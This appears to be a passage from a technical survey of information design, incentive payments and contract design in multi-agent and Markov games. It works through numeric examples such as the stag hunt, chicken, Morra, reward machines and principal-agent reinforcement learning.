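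In their example, the state is 0 or 1, and each agent wants its action to match the state. The designer wants every agent to choose action 1. The state stays the same with probability 0.8 after action 0 and switches with probability 0.8 after action 1. If every agent chooses action 1, the state spends half its time at 1. An agent with no knowledge of the past therefore thinks the two states equally likely and is willing to choose action 1, so the designer gets what it wants every time without revealing anything.

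If agents see the whole history, the designer succeeds only 52% of the time. From the previous state and action, the agent can infer that the current state is 1 with probability either 0.8 or 0.2. In the first case, the agent chooses action 1 unprompted. In the second, the designer can persuade it to do so 40% of the time, by the same calculation that gave 60% for the road. The first case occurs 20% of the time under this rule, so the overall success rate is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.52$.

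Iyer and colleagues prove that the designer's best payoff never rises when agents know more of the history. A designer facing uninformed agents could always tell them the history, so it has at least as many options as one facing informed agents. If agents learn about each step one period later than in the full-history case, a rule that looks back four steps raises the designer's success rate in the example to at least 81%. Finding such rules is hard because the agents' beliefs depend on the designer's earlier recommendations and the problem is no longer a linear program. Iyer and colleagues do not know whether a best rule exists in these intermediate cases.

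The paper offers a simpler alternative for agents whose information is old. Under its assumptions, the effect of the system's starting state fades over time, so old information leaves an agent's belief close to the long-run frequencies. A rule that ignores history will persuade these agents if it leaves a margin for beliefs that differ slightly from those frequencies. The designer's payoff is close to what it would be if the agents had no information, and the margin needed shrinks exponentially as their information gets older.

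Agents may also remember what the designer told them earlier. *Markovian Persuasion with Two States* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues, 2022) considers a myopic agent who hears a message every period but never sees the state, which changes by itself. In one example, the designer sells wine whose quality varies with the local climate. Buyers order more when they think the quality is high, and each extra case is worth less to the seller than the one before.

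Earlier work showed that if the agent has only two actions, the designer does best by maximising its immediate reward in every period. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that this fails with more actions. Without news, the buyers' belief drifts towards the long-run average. When the belief is below that average, the drift helps the seller, and maximising immediate reward is still the best policy. The seller sends messages that move the belief either up to the next level at which buyers order more or down to the previous such level.

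When the belief is above the average, the drift hurts the seller. Messages would raise the seller's immediate reward, but silence slows the belief's fall. If the belief is only just high enough for the current order, the seller should say nothing. If it is just short of the level for a larger order, the immediate gain is big enough to make messages worthwhile. The result is exact only in the limit of very short periods.

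### Broken promises, other sources and shared messages

All of these designs require the agents to believe that the designer will follow its rule. In the single-road example, a designer that has seen a bad road would rather recommend it every time than the three times in seven that its rule sets. A driver who expects this learns nothing from the recommendation and never takes the road. Wu and colleagues argue that platforms have ethical and legal reasons to follow the rule, and that agents listen only to a platform with a good reputation.

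However, a reputation for partial honesty is hard to check. A driver who finds the road bad has not caught the designer cheating, because the rule sometimes recommends a bad road. Only the long-run record can show whether the designer follows the rule. The road is good on half of the recommended trips if the designer follows it, and on 30% if the designer always recommends the road. When each agent appears only once, somebody has to collect and publish that record.

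The designer's temptation to cheat also depends on how far its aims differ from the agents'. On the first day of the ten-driver example, the designer gets its preferred number of drivers in both conditions, so it has no reason to break its rule. After a good day, the rule requires it to send five drivers to a bad road, but it would prefer to send four, so it has a reason to cheat.

Agents may have other sources of information. Suppose the single driver also listens to a radio report that is right 80% of the time, and the designer cannot hear it. The designer's original rule leaves the driver's belief at exactly 0.5 after a recommendation, so any bad report is enough to keep the driver away, and the driver takes the road only 30% of the time. The designer would do better to say nothing, since the driver would then follow the radio and take the road 38% of the time.

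The best rule against such a driver uses two messages. The stronger one raises the driver's belief to 0.8, which is just enough to outweigh a bad report. The weaker one lowers it to 0.2, at which the driver takes the road only after a good report. The designer sends the stronger message one time in six, and the driver takes the road 43% of the time, down from 60% without the radio, even though the rule accounts for the radio.

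Zhang and Zhu model competing sources in a dynamic game. In every period, each agent receives signals from several sources, picks one of them, and then acts. The designer controls one source and the others are fixed. Zhang and Zhu prove that the designer can consider only designs in which every agent picks the designer's signal, because these can produce any equilibrium behaviour that the other designs can. The designer therefore doesn't have to predict which source each agent will choose. It can still bring about only behaviour that is an equilibrium for the agents, as Zhang and Zhu (2021) stress in a companion paper, *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System*. Their agents also use only one signal at a time, whereas the driver with the radio combines two, which greatly reduces the designer's influence.

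Private recommendations fail in another way if agents compare them. Ten drivers who pooled their messages on the first day would count either four or eight recommendations for the risky road, and so would know its condition. Even if only two drivers compare messages, and one has heard "safe" and the other "risky", the driver who heard "safe" will raise their estimate of the chance that the risky road is good from 25% to 40%, and would gain 0.12 on average by switching to it. A designer that expects drivers to talk can announce the road's condition to everybody. In this example, that lowers the designer's expected total for the day only from 13.6 to 13.3, provided that four drivers take the risky road when it is bad.

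## Paying for actions the designer can observe

Private recommendations and selective disclosure stop working when agents compare what they have heard. Payments don't depend on secrecy. If the designer can see what each agent does, it can publicly announce what it will pay for, and the agents can judge whether the offer is worth taking.

### Promises the designer never has to keep

Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare, which either can do alone.

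| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 hunts stag | 4 and 4 | 0 and 3 |
| Hunter 1 hunts hare | 3 and 0 | 3 and 3 |

Both hunters choosing stag is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing hare, and a hunter who doubts that the other will hunt stag will prefer hare. Suppose the designer promises 3.1 to anyone left hunting stag alone. A hunter who chooses stag now earns 4 if the other joins in and 3.1 if not, while one who chooses hare earns 3 either way. Both hunters therefore choose stag, and the designer pays nothing because neither is left alone.

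In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) named this approach after $k$, the most the designer may have to pay once the agents have responded to its promises. Their designer cannot change the rules, forbid an action or fine anybody. It only needs to see the agents' actions and have a reputation for paying what it owes. It assumes only that the agents avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. An agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to guess what the others will do, so the designer doesn't have to worry about which equilibrium the agents will settle on.

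In a prisoner's dilemma, the designer has to spend money to get both agents to cooperate. Suppose each of two agents earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. The designer can promise an agent just over 1 if it cooperates alone, and never has to pay this because both agents cooperate. But an agent that expects the other to cooperate still gains 2 by defecting, so the designer must pay each agent 2 whenever both cooperate, or 4 in total.

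Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the same calculation works for any finite game in which every agent has at least two actions. If $z$ is the combination of actions the designer wants and $U_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, the cost is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \left[\max_{a} U_i(a, z_{-i}) - U_i(z)\right],$$

the sum of the agents' best gains from deviating alone. The designer cannot pay less, because an agent that could gain more by deviating would do so. It need not pay more either. Its other promises apply only when somebody departs from the target, so it can make them as large as necessary. A target therefore costs nothing exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium.

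The best outcome to target may change once the designer accounts for the payments. Suppose the designer's reward is the agents' total payoff from the prisoner's dilemma minus what it pays them. Mutual defection gives the designer 2. Joint cooperation is worth 6 but requires payments of 4, so it also leaves 2. If the designer asks only agent 1 to cooperate, the total payoff is 5. Agent 1 would gain 1 by defecting and agent 2 has nothing to gain by switching, so the designer pays 1 and keeps 4.

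*Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) defines leverage as what a designer gains from a target after subtracting the payments made to reach it. The paper finds that both benevolent and malicious designers can often change the agents' total payoff by more than they spend. In the stag hunt, for example, a malicious designer can make hare the dominant choice by promising 1.1 to anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. Both then hunt hare, so their total payoff falls from 8 to 6 and the designer pays nothing.

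A designer who would be content with any of several outcomes can sometimes pay less by accepting all of them than by insisting on one. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Any single outcome costs the designer 2, because the loser could gain 2 by turning its coin over. Accepting all four outcomes costs nothing. But finding the cheapest promises for a set of outcomes is hard in general. *Game Implementation* (2022) reports a flaw in Monderer and Tennenholtz's original proof of this, and proves that the problem is NP-hard even with two players and a designer who cannot spend anything.

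### Backing recommendations with promises

In the game of chicken, private recommendations raised the agents' best equilibrium total to 10.5, but the agents could still ignore the mediator and settle on an equilibrium worth 9. Monderer and Tennenholtz show how promises of payment can prevent this. The designer draws and sends its recommendations as before, but also promises to pay any agent that obeys while the other disobeys, so it pays nothing if both obey. In chicken, a promise of 4 is enough to make obeying at least as good as disobeying, whatever the other agent does.

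The 10.5 design still has a weakness, because an agent told to yield earns the same by going if the other agent obeys. It is therefore an equilibrium for agent 1 to obey and agent 2 always to go. Agent 2 then disobeys three times in four, and each time the designer owes agent 1 a payment of 4. The agents' total before payments falls to 6.75, and the designer pays out 3 on average. The slightly more cautious odds that gave a total of 10.47 prevent this. With the same promised payment, they make obeying strictly better for each agent, whatever the other does.

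### Prices when actions affect the future

In a system that changes over time, the designer has to compare current rewards plus continuation values. Suppose it wants the agents to follow a Markov rule that recommends the pair $(m^1, m^2)$ in state $x$ at step $t$, with no randomisation. As before, let $R^i_t(u, m^j)$ be agent $i$'s reward from action $u$ plus its continuation value, now including any later payments. The designer must pay

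$$p^i_t(x) = \max_u R^i_t(u, m^j) - R^i_t(m^i, m^j).$$

With these payments, an agent that follows the rule $\mu$ earns exactly what its best unpaid plan would have earned. The expected cost over all steps is therefore

$$\sum_i \left[\max_{g^i} J^i(g^i, \mu^j) - J^i(\mu)\right],$$

where $J^i$ leaves out the payments. This is Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula with whole plans in place of single actions. No other payments would be cheaper, because each agent can always turn down the money and follow its best plan.

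In the shared channel with capacity 3 and two packets in each buffer, the operator wants each sender to send one packet. In the last step, a sender would gain 1 by sending both of its packets, so the operator would have to pay each sender 1 to prevent this. One step earlier, a sender would gain only 0.43, given the recommendations from the backward procedure for the last step, so the two payments would total 0.86. Over the two steps, direct control would earn the operator only 0.17 more than the best recommendations found earlier, so the operator should not make these payments.

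The designer can pay less if its target depends on the agents' past behaviour. In the three-action game that the agents play twice, the designer wants M in the first step and R in the second. If it wants R regardless of what happened in the first step, an agent can earn 8 by playing L first but only 7 by obeying, so the designer must pay each agent 1. If the target switches to L after any disobedience, the agents obey without payment. The designer can also ensure that the agents make this switch by promising payments that it won't have to make. Such promises can make either R or L dominant in the last step, because both agents playing R and both playing L are equilibria of that step.

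### Choosing the rewards themselves

A designer with more authority can replace the agents' rewards instead of adding to them. McMahan and colleagues study a designer that can set every reward anywhere between $-B$ and $B$ but cannot change how the state evolves, much as a government can change tolls more easily than roads. They ask which behaviours are strictly installable. A behaviour is strictly installable if some choice of rewards makes it an equilibrium in which any agent that deviates alone is worse off.

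Under Nash equilibrium, the designer can strictly install only behaviour without randomisation, because agents must be indifferent between the actions they mix.

Private recommendations relax this restriction because they change what an agent expects. In the 10.5 design for chicken, an agent told to yield thinks the other will yield with probability 2/3, and an agent told to go is certain the other will yield. The designer can choose rewards that make yielding better in the first case and going better in the second. McMahan and colleagues prove that a behaviour is strictly installable as a correlated equilibrium exactly when any two actions recommended to the same agent give it different beliefs about what the others will do. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, where agents decide whether to obey before they hear their recommendations, it is enough that each agent with more than one possible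 recommendation has at least two that would give it different beliefs.

Their proof includes a simple formula for the rewards. An agent that takes action $j$ earns more when the others do what they would probably do if the designer had recommended $j$. In the chicken design with $B = 1$, this formula gives an agent told to yield 0.75 for obeying and 0.67 for going, a margin of 0.08. The following rewards widen the margin to 0.4 after either recommendation, which is the most the bounds allow.

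| | Other agent yields | Other agent goes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | −0.2 | 1 |
| Agent goes | 0.2 | −1 |

An agent told to yield expects $\tfrac23(-0.2) + \tfrac13(1) = 0.2$ from obeying and $-0.2$ from going. An agent told to go also expects $0.2$ from obeying and $-0.2$ from disobeying. The margin between obeying and disobeying matters if agents don't bother to avoid small losses. If the target involves no randomisation, the designer can make the margin as large as $2B$ by paying $B$ for the target action and $-B$ for any other.

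When the designer also cares about the cost of the rewards, it can find the best ones with a linear program. The unknowns are the rewards, and the constraints are the bounds and a minimum margin for every agent in every state. Because the target behaviour is fixed in advance, continuation values are weighted sums of rewards, and a single linear program covers every step. This was not possible when the designer was choosing recommendations, because the constraints multiplied current probabilities by future values.

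McMahan and colleagues warn against solving for the rewards one step at a time. Suppose an agent would give up 3 by following the target today, and the designer can add at most 2 to any reward. If the designer has already fixed tomorrow's rewards, it will conclude that the target is out of reach. But if following the target leads to a different state than deviating does, the designer can add 2 today and just over 1 in that state tomorrow.

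The cheapest design also depends on how the designer counts costs. One measure from McMahan and colleagues counts only the changes to rewards that take effect when the agents follow the target. By that measure, making cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma costs nothing. The designer fines each agent 2.1 for defecting, whatever the other agent does, and never collects the fine because both agents cooperate. Without the power to fine, it would have to pay 4. Another of their measures counts every change, including those that never take effect, and suits a designer that has difficulty changing the published rewards.

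### Making the target the only equilibrium

A game with a strict equilibrium can have other equilibria. Both equilibria of the stag hunt were strict before the designer made any promise. An equilibrium can also be unique without being strict. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move a third of the time, so the other player does equally well with any move.

In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest change in rewards that makes a target the only equilibrium, even if the target involves randomisation. They study two-player games in which one player always wins what the other loses. In a single-step game, a target is the only equilibrium exactly when each player earns the same from every action it uses, each earns strictly less from any action it doesn't use, and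 the equations that make the used actions equally good have a single solution. Wu and colleagues express the last condition by requiring a certain matrix to be invertible.

The last condition means that both players must use the same number of actions. Player 2's odds have to make player 1 indifferent among the actions it uses. If player 2 uses three actions and player 1 only two, there are too few equations to determine the odds, and player 2 could change them slightly without upsetting the equilibrium. In a game with several steps, the condition must hold in every state at every step. The designer may also want the game to have a particular value, meaning player 1's expected total reward at equilibrium. If the game has $H$ steps and rewards must lie between $-b$ and $b$, the designer can choose any value strictly between $-Hb$ and $Hb$. Wu and colleagues prove that a suitable game exists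 whenever these requirements hold.

Invertibility is awkward to include in an optimisation, so their algorithm, Relax And Perturb, first finds the rewards that minimise the cost while satisfying the other conditions by a small margin. This is a linear program if the cost is a sum of absolute changes. The algorithm then adds a small random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game whose only equilibrium is the target and whose value is zero. This preserves the value of the original game and the conditions already met, and makes the matrix invertible with probability 1. The extra cost shrinks to zero as the margins do.

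In slides on the same work, McMahan, Wu and colleagues apply the method to a simplified version of two-finger Morra. Both players show one or two fingers. Player 1 wins the total number of fingers if it is even, and player 2 wins it if it is odd. In equilibrium, each shows one finger with probability 7/12, and player 2 wins 1/12 per round on average. The designer wants to keep these probabilities but make the game fair. The table gives player 1's winnings before and after the change.

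| | Player 2 shows one finger | Player 2 shows two fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows one finger | 2, now 2.04 | −3, now −2.86 |
| Player 1 shows two fingers | −3, now −2.86 | 4, still 4 |

If player 1 keeps to its odds, it now breaks even whichever number player 2 shows:

$$\tfrac{7}{12}(2.04) - \tfrac{5}{12}(2.86) \approx 0, \qquad -\tfrac{7}{12}(2.86) + \tfrac{5}{12}(4) \approx 0.$$

The entries change by about 0.327 in total, compared with 0.333 for the obvious remedy of adding 1/12 to all four. The saving disappears if the designer pays for the difference in every round, a cost that Wu and colleagues also consider. Both versions then cost 1/12 per round on average, and no fair version with the same odds can cost less, because player 1's average winnings have to rise by 1/12.

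Changing how often players choose each move can be just as simple. In a version of rock-paper-scissors that adds fire and water, players in equilibrium choose fire and water a third of the time each and the other three moves a ninth of the time each. A designer who wants odds that people can remember can raise the stakes between fire and water from 1 to 3, which makes players choose all five moves equally often.

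### Payments with a memory

The switch from R to L in the repeated game required the designer to remember what the agents had done. Najib and Perelli pay agents using automata called reward machines, which have a limited memory of this kind. The agents and the designer care about their average reward per step over an endless run.

In one of Najib and Perelli's examples, a robot carries goods from a top location to a middle one through a left or right corridor. The designer earns 2 whenever the robot reaches the middle and 1 whenever it uses the left corridor. The robot earns nothing anywhere, so it loses nothing by shuttling forever between the top and the right corridor, which leaves the designer with 0. The designer can pay the robot at most 1 per step.

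If the designer pays the robot 1 for every visit to the middle, the robot still has no reason to prefer the left corridor. Each delivery by the right corridor takes three steps and earns the designer $2 - 1 = 1$, an average of 1/3 per step. A machine that remembers the last location can limit payment to deliveries by the left corridor. The robot then always goes left, and the designer averages $(1 + 2 - 1)/3 = 2/3$ per step.

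A larger machine can pay the robot after every second delivery, which raises the designer's average to 5/6. If it pays after every $n$ deliveries, the average is $1 - 1/(3n)$. As $n$ grows, this approaches 1, the average the designer would earn if the robot worked for nothing, but never reaches it, so no machine is best. The average payment can be this small because the robot gives up nothing by making deliveries and is infinitely patient. If making deliveries meant giving up 0.1 per step, the designer would have to pay the robot an average of at least 0.1 per step.

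In Najib and Perelli's weak problem, a reward machine must raise the designer's best equilibrium payoff by more than a given amount, and in the strong problem it must raise the worst one by more than that amount. Because a best machine may not exist, they accept answers accurate to within any chosen error. They prove that the strong problem is NP-hard and the weak one is coNP-hard, so recognising when no such improvement is possible in the weak problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP. They also state that an algorithm that can call a solver for NP problems can solve both in polynomial time.

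Najib and Perelli's method adds the designer to the game as an extra player whose moves are payments. For the weak problem, it correctly searches for the combination of payments and agents' equilibrium that gives the designer the highest payoff. For the strong problem, it searches for the combination that gives the lowest payoff, but the designer wants the payments whose worst equilibrium is as good as possible. The method therefore finds the worst payments as well as the worst equilibrium, and since paying nothing is one of the options, it can never find an improvement. In the robot example, it would give 0 as the highest worst-case payoff the designer can guarantee, although the machine that pays for the left corridor guarantees 2/3. The strong problem may still be solvable in this way, but their argument doesn't prove it.

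Najib and Perelli's hardness proof for the strong problem also uses payments in an unusual way. Two agents are indifferent between two outcomes that are bad for the designer. The designer pays one agent for the first outcome and the other agent for the second, so they end up playing matching pennies. Najib and Perelli don't allow randomised strategies, and matching pennies has no equilibrium without them, so neither bad outcome is an equilibrium. If the agents could randomise, they would have an equilibrium again, and the designer would be paying for a bad outcome.

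### When promises fail

The designer must be able to pay what it promises, even if it expects never to have to. If a hunter thinks there is only an even chance that the designer would pay, the promise of 3.1 is worth 1.55 if that hunter is left alone, and hare is again the safer choice. Doubling the promise would restore the incentive only if the hunter found the larger sum equally believable. To be believed, the designer may have to set money aside where the agents can see it, which ties up funds even if it never pays.

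Agents also make mistakes. If each hunter accidentally hunts hare 1% of the time, one of them ends up hunting stag alone in about 2% of hunts, and the designer pays about 0.06 per hunt on average, which is small compared with the improvement of 2. But the average payment grows with the size of the promise, and Monderer and Tennenholtz warn that system failures could force a designer to make payments it had hoped to avoid.

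They also mention collusion, and their opening example is vulnerable to it. Two agents choose between a fast service provider, worth 6 to an agent using it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a provider halves its value to each agent. To separate them, the designer promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 the same if both choose the slow one. Fast is then dominant for agent 1 and slow for agent 2, so they choose different providers and the designer pays nothing. But if the agents collude, they can both choose the fast provider and share $3 + 3 + 10 = 16$, instead of the 10 they earn apart. The designer can prevent this by promising less. Promises of 1.1 and 4.1 still make the same choices dominant, but the agents would get at most 8.1 in total by choosing the same provider, which is less than they earn apart.

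A rival designer who makes promises of its own can do more damage. Suppose one designer offers 3.1 to anyone who hunts stag alone, and another offers 1.1 to anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. Either offer by itself would cost nothing, but together they make each hunter want to do the opposite of the other. In equilibrium, one hunter receives 3.1 for hunting stag alone and the other earns 4.1 from hunting hare. Both designers have to pay, and the hunt itself yields only 3 in total.

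Seeing the agents' actions may not be enough if the designer doesn't know the agents' preferences. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which the designer wants one type of agent to choose up and another to choose down, but cannot tell the types apart. When the other agent takes a particular action, the first type loses 7 by choosing up, so the payment for up would have to exceed the payment for down by at least 7. The second type loses 1 by choosing down, so the payment for down would have to exceed the payment for up by at least 1. The designer cannot meet both conditions, whatever its budget.

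Payments can also change who takes part. In the original game of Morra, player 2 wins on average. In the fair version, player 2 only breaks even and so may refuse to play. McMahan and colleagues assume the set of agents is fixed, but a designer using their linear program could require that each agent's expected payoff be at least what it could earn elsewhere. If the target is fixed, this adds only one linear constraint per agent.

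Entry by new senders is harder to deal with. If the channel operator pays 1 for every packet a sender holds back, outsiders have a reason to join and collect payment for holding back packets they never meant to send. Each newcomer adds to the operator's bill without reducing traffic on the channel. To exclude these newcomers, the operator would need to know which packets they would have sent without the payment, and it cannot learn that by watching what they do.

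## Paying for results when actions are hidden

A designer who cannot see an agent's actions can base payment only on outcomes. The channel operator, for example, sees only whether a transmission got through. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The designer benefits from an action and the agent bears its cost, but the designer cannot see whether the agent took it. The designer offers a contract, which lists a payment for each possible outcome.

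### One hidden action

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent can either work, at a cost of 0.8, or do nothing for free. The outcome is good with probability 0.9 if the agent works and 0.1 if it does not. A good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the designer, and a bad one is worth nothing. If the designer pays $b$ after a good outcome and nothing after a bad one, the agent is willing to work when

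$$0.9b - 0.8 \ge 0.1b, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad b \ge 1.$$

With a payment of 1, the designer keeps $0.9(14/9 - 1) = 0.5$ on average, compared with about 0.16 if it offers no contract. If the designer controlled the agent directly and bore the cost of the work, it would get $0.9 \times 14/9 - 0.8 = 0.6$. The difference of 0.1 goes to the agent, which receives 0.9 on average for work that costs it 0.8.

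The designer has to leave the agent this surplus because of limited liability, the rule that payments cannot be negative. Without that rule, the designer could pay the agent 0.9 after a good outcome and charge it 0.1 after a bad one. The two payments would differ by 1 as before, so the agent would still be willing to work, but the average payment would fall to 0.8. If the agent cares only about its average payment, hidden actions cost this designer extra only when it also cannot impose charges.

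The agent's surplus grows as the outcome becomes a less reliable sign of work. If the probability of a good outcome were 0.8 with work and 0.2 without it, instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the designer would have to pay 1.33 and would keep 0.18. It would get more, 0.31, by offering nothing, although direct control would give it 0.44. If the outcome is the same whether or not the agent works, no contract can induce work. In the last step of the channel with capacity 3 and two packets in each buffer, all packets get through if each sender sends one, but also if one sender sends two and the other sends one. A payment for success therefore gives neither sender a reason to hold back.

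More evidence helps the designer. In *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), the designer judges an agent's effort from a series of noisy measurements of a changing system. To see why a series is useful, suppose the agent in the example had to decide once whether to work for both of two steps, and the designer waited for both outcomes before paying. The designer could pay 2 only if both were good, which happens 81% of the time if the agent works and 1% of the time if it doesn't. The agent would still be willing to work, but its surplus over the two steps would fall from 0.2 to 0.02.

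### How one contract changes the price of another

In a principal-agent Markov decision process, the designer (the principal) offers a contract in each state. The agent sees the contract and takes an action the designer cannot observe. The outcome determines the payment and the next state, though the next state may also depend on further chance.

A farsighted agent also considers where each outcome leads. Let $U_{\text{good}}$ and $U_{\text{bad}}$ be its continuation values after the two outcomes in the example. The smallest sufficient payment is now

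$$b = 1 - (U_{\text{good}} - U_{\text{bad}}).$$

If a good outcome improves the agent's prospects, the designer can pay less for it. If it worsens them, the designer must pay more.

Ivanov and colleagues extend the example to two steps. A good first outcome leads to one state and a bad one to another, and the agent faces the same choice again in both. The designer pays 1 for a good outcome in either state. The agent therefore expects the same surplus of 0.1 in both, so the payment for a good first outcome is also 1. Over the two steps, the designer earns 1 and the agent earns 0.2.

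Now suppose that in the state after a good outcome, the designer earns 0.5 without any work from the agent. The designer has no reason to offer a contract there, so the agent can earn its later surplus of 0.1 only after a bad outcome. To persuade the agent to work in the first step, the designer must raise the first payment to 1.1, and the designer's total falls to 0.91.

When the designer can see actions, these effects disappear, because paying exactly what the agent gives up leaves the agent's continuation values unchanged.

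### Letting the designer and agent take turns

Ivanov and colleagues treat the designer as a player and look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, so in every state the designer must offer the contract that is best for it, given how the agent will respond. The designer can find this equilibrium by working backwards. For each state and action, it solves a linear program to find the cheapest contract that makes the agent willing to take that action. In each state, it then offers the contract that leaves it the most after paying the agent.

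Their algorithm reaches the same solution without explicitly working backwards. It starts with arbitrary contracts, such as ones that pay nothing. In each round, the agent works out its best response to any contract it might be offered now, assuming later contracts stay as they are. The designer then chooses the best contracts for itself, given that response.

In the variation where the first payment had to be 1.1, the designer sets that payment at 1 in the first round, because the agent expects nothing from later steps. It also offers 1 in the state after a bad outcome. In the second round, the agent anticipates this later offer and would refuse to work for 1, so the designer raises the first payment to 1.1. The first round always gets the last step right, and each further round gets at least one earlier step right, so the algorithm needs at most as many rounds as there are steps.

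The procedure can cycle forever if the process has no last step. Ivanov and colleagues describe an endless process with two states in which the designer earns 1.5 whenever the state changes. The designer first offers the agent 1.25 for leaving state 1. The agent now values being in state 1, where it can expect this offer again, so it would leave only for 1.65. That is more than the designer gains from the change, so the designer withdraws the offer. The agent's expectations then return to where they started, and the cycle repeats.

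Each half of a round is an ordinary planning problem with one decision maker, so a designer who does not know how the system works can solve both halves by reinforcement learning, which improves decisions by trial and error. Ivanov and colleagues tested this with a single agent on three randomly generated ten-step projects, each with 1,023 states. When the agent responded perfectly, the learned contracts earned the designer about 2% less than the best contracts, even though they encouraged the wrong action in about a tenth of the states.

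Small errors can reduce the designer's reward much more than this. In the one-step example, a payment of 0.99 instead of 1 reduces the designer's average reward from 0.5 to 0.06, because the agent stops working. A payment of 1.01 reduces it only to 0.49. Ivanov and colleagues therefore suggest adding a small margin to each payment, which they call nudging.

A margin also protects a designer whose agent ignores small gains. In *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the agent may take any action that is close enough to its best one. If the agent might ignore gains of up to 0.04, the payment in the example has to rise to just over 1.05, and the designer keeps about 0.45. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best contract in the one-step problem.

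### Two learning agents and a field of coins

Ivanov and colleagues also tried their method on the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. They earn the most in total by leaving each other's coins alone, but agents that learn selfishly take coins of both colours. The designer wants a high total and low payments. The experiment tests whether payments work over many steps with agents that are still learning. It does not test moral hazard, because the designer sees every move.

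The designer recommends moves and tries to make following them the best choice, whatever the other agent does, as Monderer and Tennenholtz proposed for one-shot games. Calculating this exactly would require considering everything the other agent might do later. Ivanov and colleagues simplify the calculation by assuming that each agent follows either all the recommendations or none of them.

They first trained the designer with access to the agents' estimates of their own future rewards. They then fixed its policy and trained two new agents from scratch, each pursuing its own reward. On a seven-by-seven grid with 50 steps per game, the new agents earned about as much in total, before payments, as agents trained to cooperate. The designer's payments came to just over 30% of that total, and the agents followed its recommendations in 80% to 90% of states. A simpler scheme with the same budget,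 which paid out a constant share of the agents' rewards, led to a much lower total.

The method did worse on a smaller grid, three by three with 20 steps. The new agents fell short of the cooperative total, and the learned payments did no better than the constant share. When the other agent was also learning, an agent could earn 5% to 10% more by departing from the recommendations than by following them. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that their simplifying assumption caused the failure. When they increased the payments by 10% of the agents' total reward, the agents reached the cooperative total. The failure did not appear while they were training the designer, which is a good reason to test a design on agents it was not trained with.

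### What a threat is worth

So far, the designer has offered whatever contract is best for it in the current state. A designer that can commit in advance may do better by promising a contract that will be worse for it when the time comes. In the two-step example, suppose the designer commits to paying nothing in the second step after a bad outcome. The agent's continuation value is then 0.1 after a good outcome and zero after a bad one, so a first payment of 0.9 is enough.

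| | Designer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts | 0.31 | 0 |
| Best contract in every state | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Commitment to pay nothing after a bad first outcome | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| Direct control, with the cost of work charged to the designer | 1.20 | 0 |

Ivanov and colleagues give 1.04 for the committed designer, but this leaves out the good outcomes that it sometimes gets without paying.

The threat is wasteful because the designer sometimes has to carry it out against an agent that worked. One time in ten, the first outcome is bad despite the agent's work, and the agent then does nothing in the second step. Both sides would then gain from a new contract, with the designer earning 0.5 instead of 0.16 and the agent 0.1 instead of nothing. But if the agent expects the designer to give in, a first payment of 0.9 is too small, and the designer's total falls to 0.57. Ivanov and colleagues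 prefer the subgame perfect solution partly for this reason, and partly because learning agents make mistakes that would trigger the punishment.

Commitment is more valuable when the outcome shows clearly what the agent did. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, give an example with two tasks. The first costs the agent 1/4 and is worth 1 to the designer, which can tell from the next state whether the agent did it. The second costs 1/2 and is worth 2. The agent can also do the second task carelessly, at a cost of 1/8, and succeed half the time. To get careful work, the designer must pay $p$ for success such that

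$$p - \tfrac12 \ge \tfrac12 p - \tfrac18, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p \ge \tfrac34,$$

which leaves the agent a surplus of 1/4.

The system returns to the same state before the second task whether or not the agent did the first. Under a Markov rule, the designer must therefore offer the same second contract in both cases and pay 1/4 for the first task. The designer earns $3/4 + 5/4 = 2$. A designer with a memory pays nothing for the first task and offers the second contract only to an agent that did it. The agent's surplus of 1/4 from the second task just covers the cost of the first, so the designer earns 9/4.

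This matches what the designer could achieve by controlling the agent's actions directly, because the designer has to leave the agent that surplus anyway and can use it to pay for earlier work. The threat of punishment wastes nothing because an agent that does the first task is never punished by accident.

### What commitment costs to compute

The best contracts under commitment are harder to find than the subgame perfect ones. Bollini and colleagues prove that getting within some fixed percentage of the best Markov rule is NP-hard. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) conflicts with this, stating that a backward calculation finds the best contracts in polynomial time for a designer that commits in advance. The two-step example shows that this claim is wrong. The contracts from the backward calculation earn the designer 1, while committing to pay nothing after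 a bad first outcome earns 1.06, with contracts that also depend only on the current state. Like Sun and Nayyar's procedure, the calculation fixes later steps before considering how they affect earlier ones, so it finds the subgame perfect contracts instead.

A designer with memory can avoid the hardness result by keeping track of promised values, as in the work of Bernasconi and colleagues on advice. Bollini and colleagues had to adapt this method because their designer cannot see whether the agent obeyed. The designer can adjust the promise based only on the outcome, so an agent that shirks but gets a good outcome by luck is treated as if it had worked. The promised values also have to be exact, whereas Bernasconi and colleagues needed only minimums.

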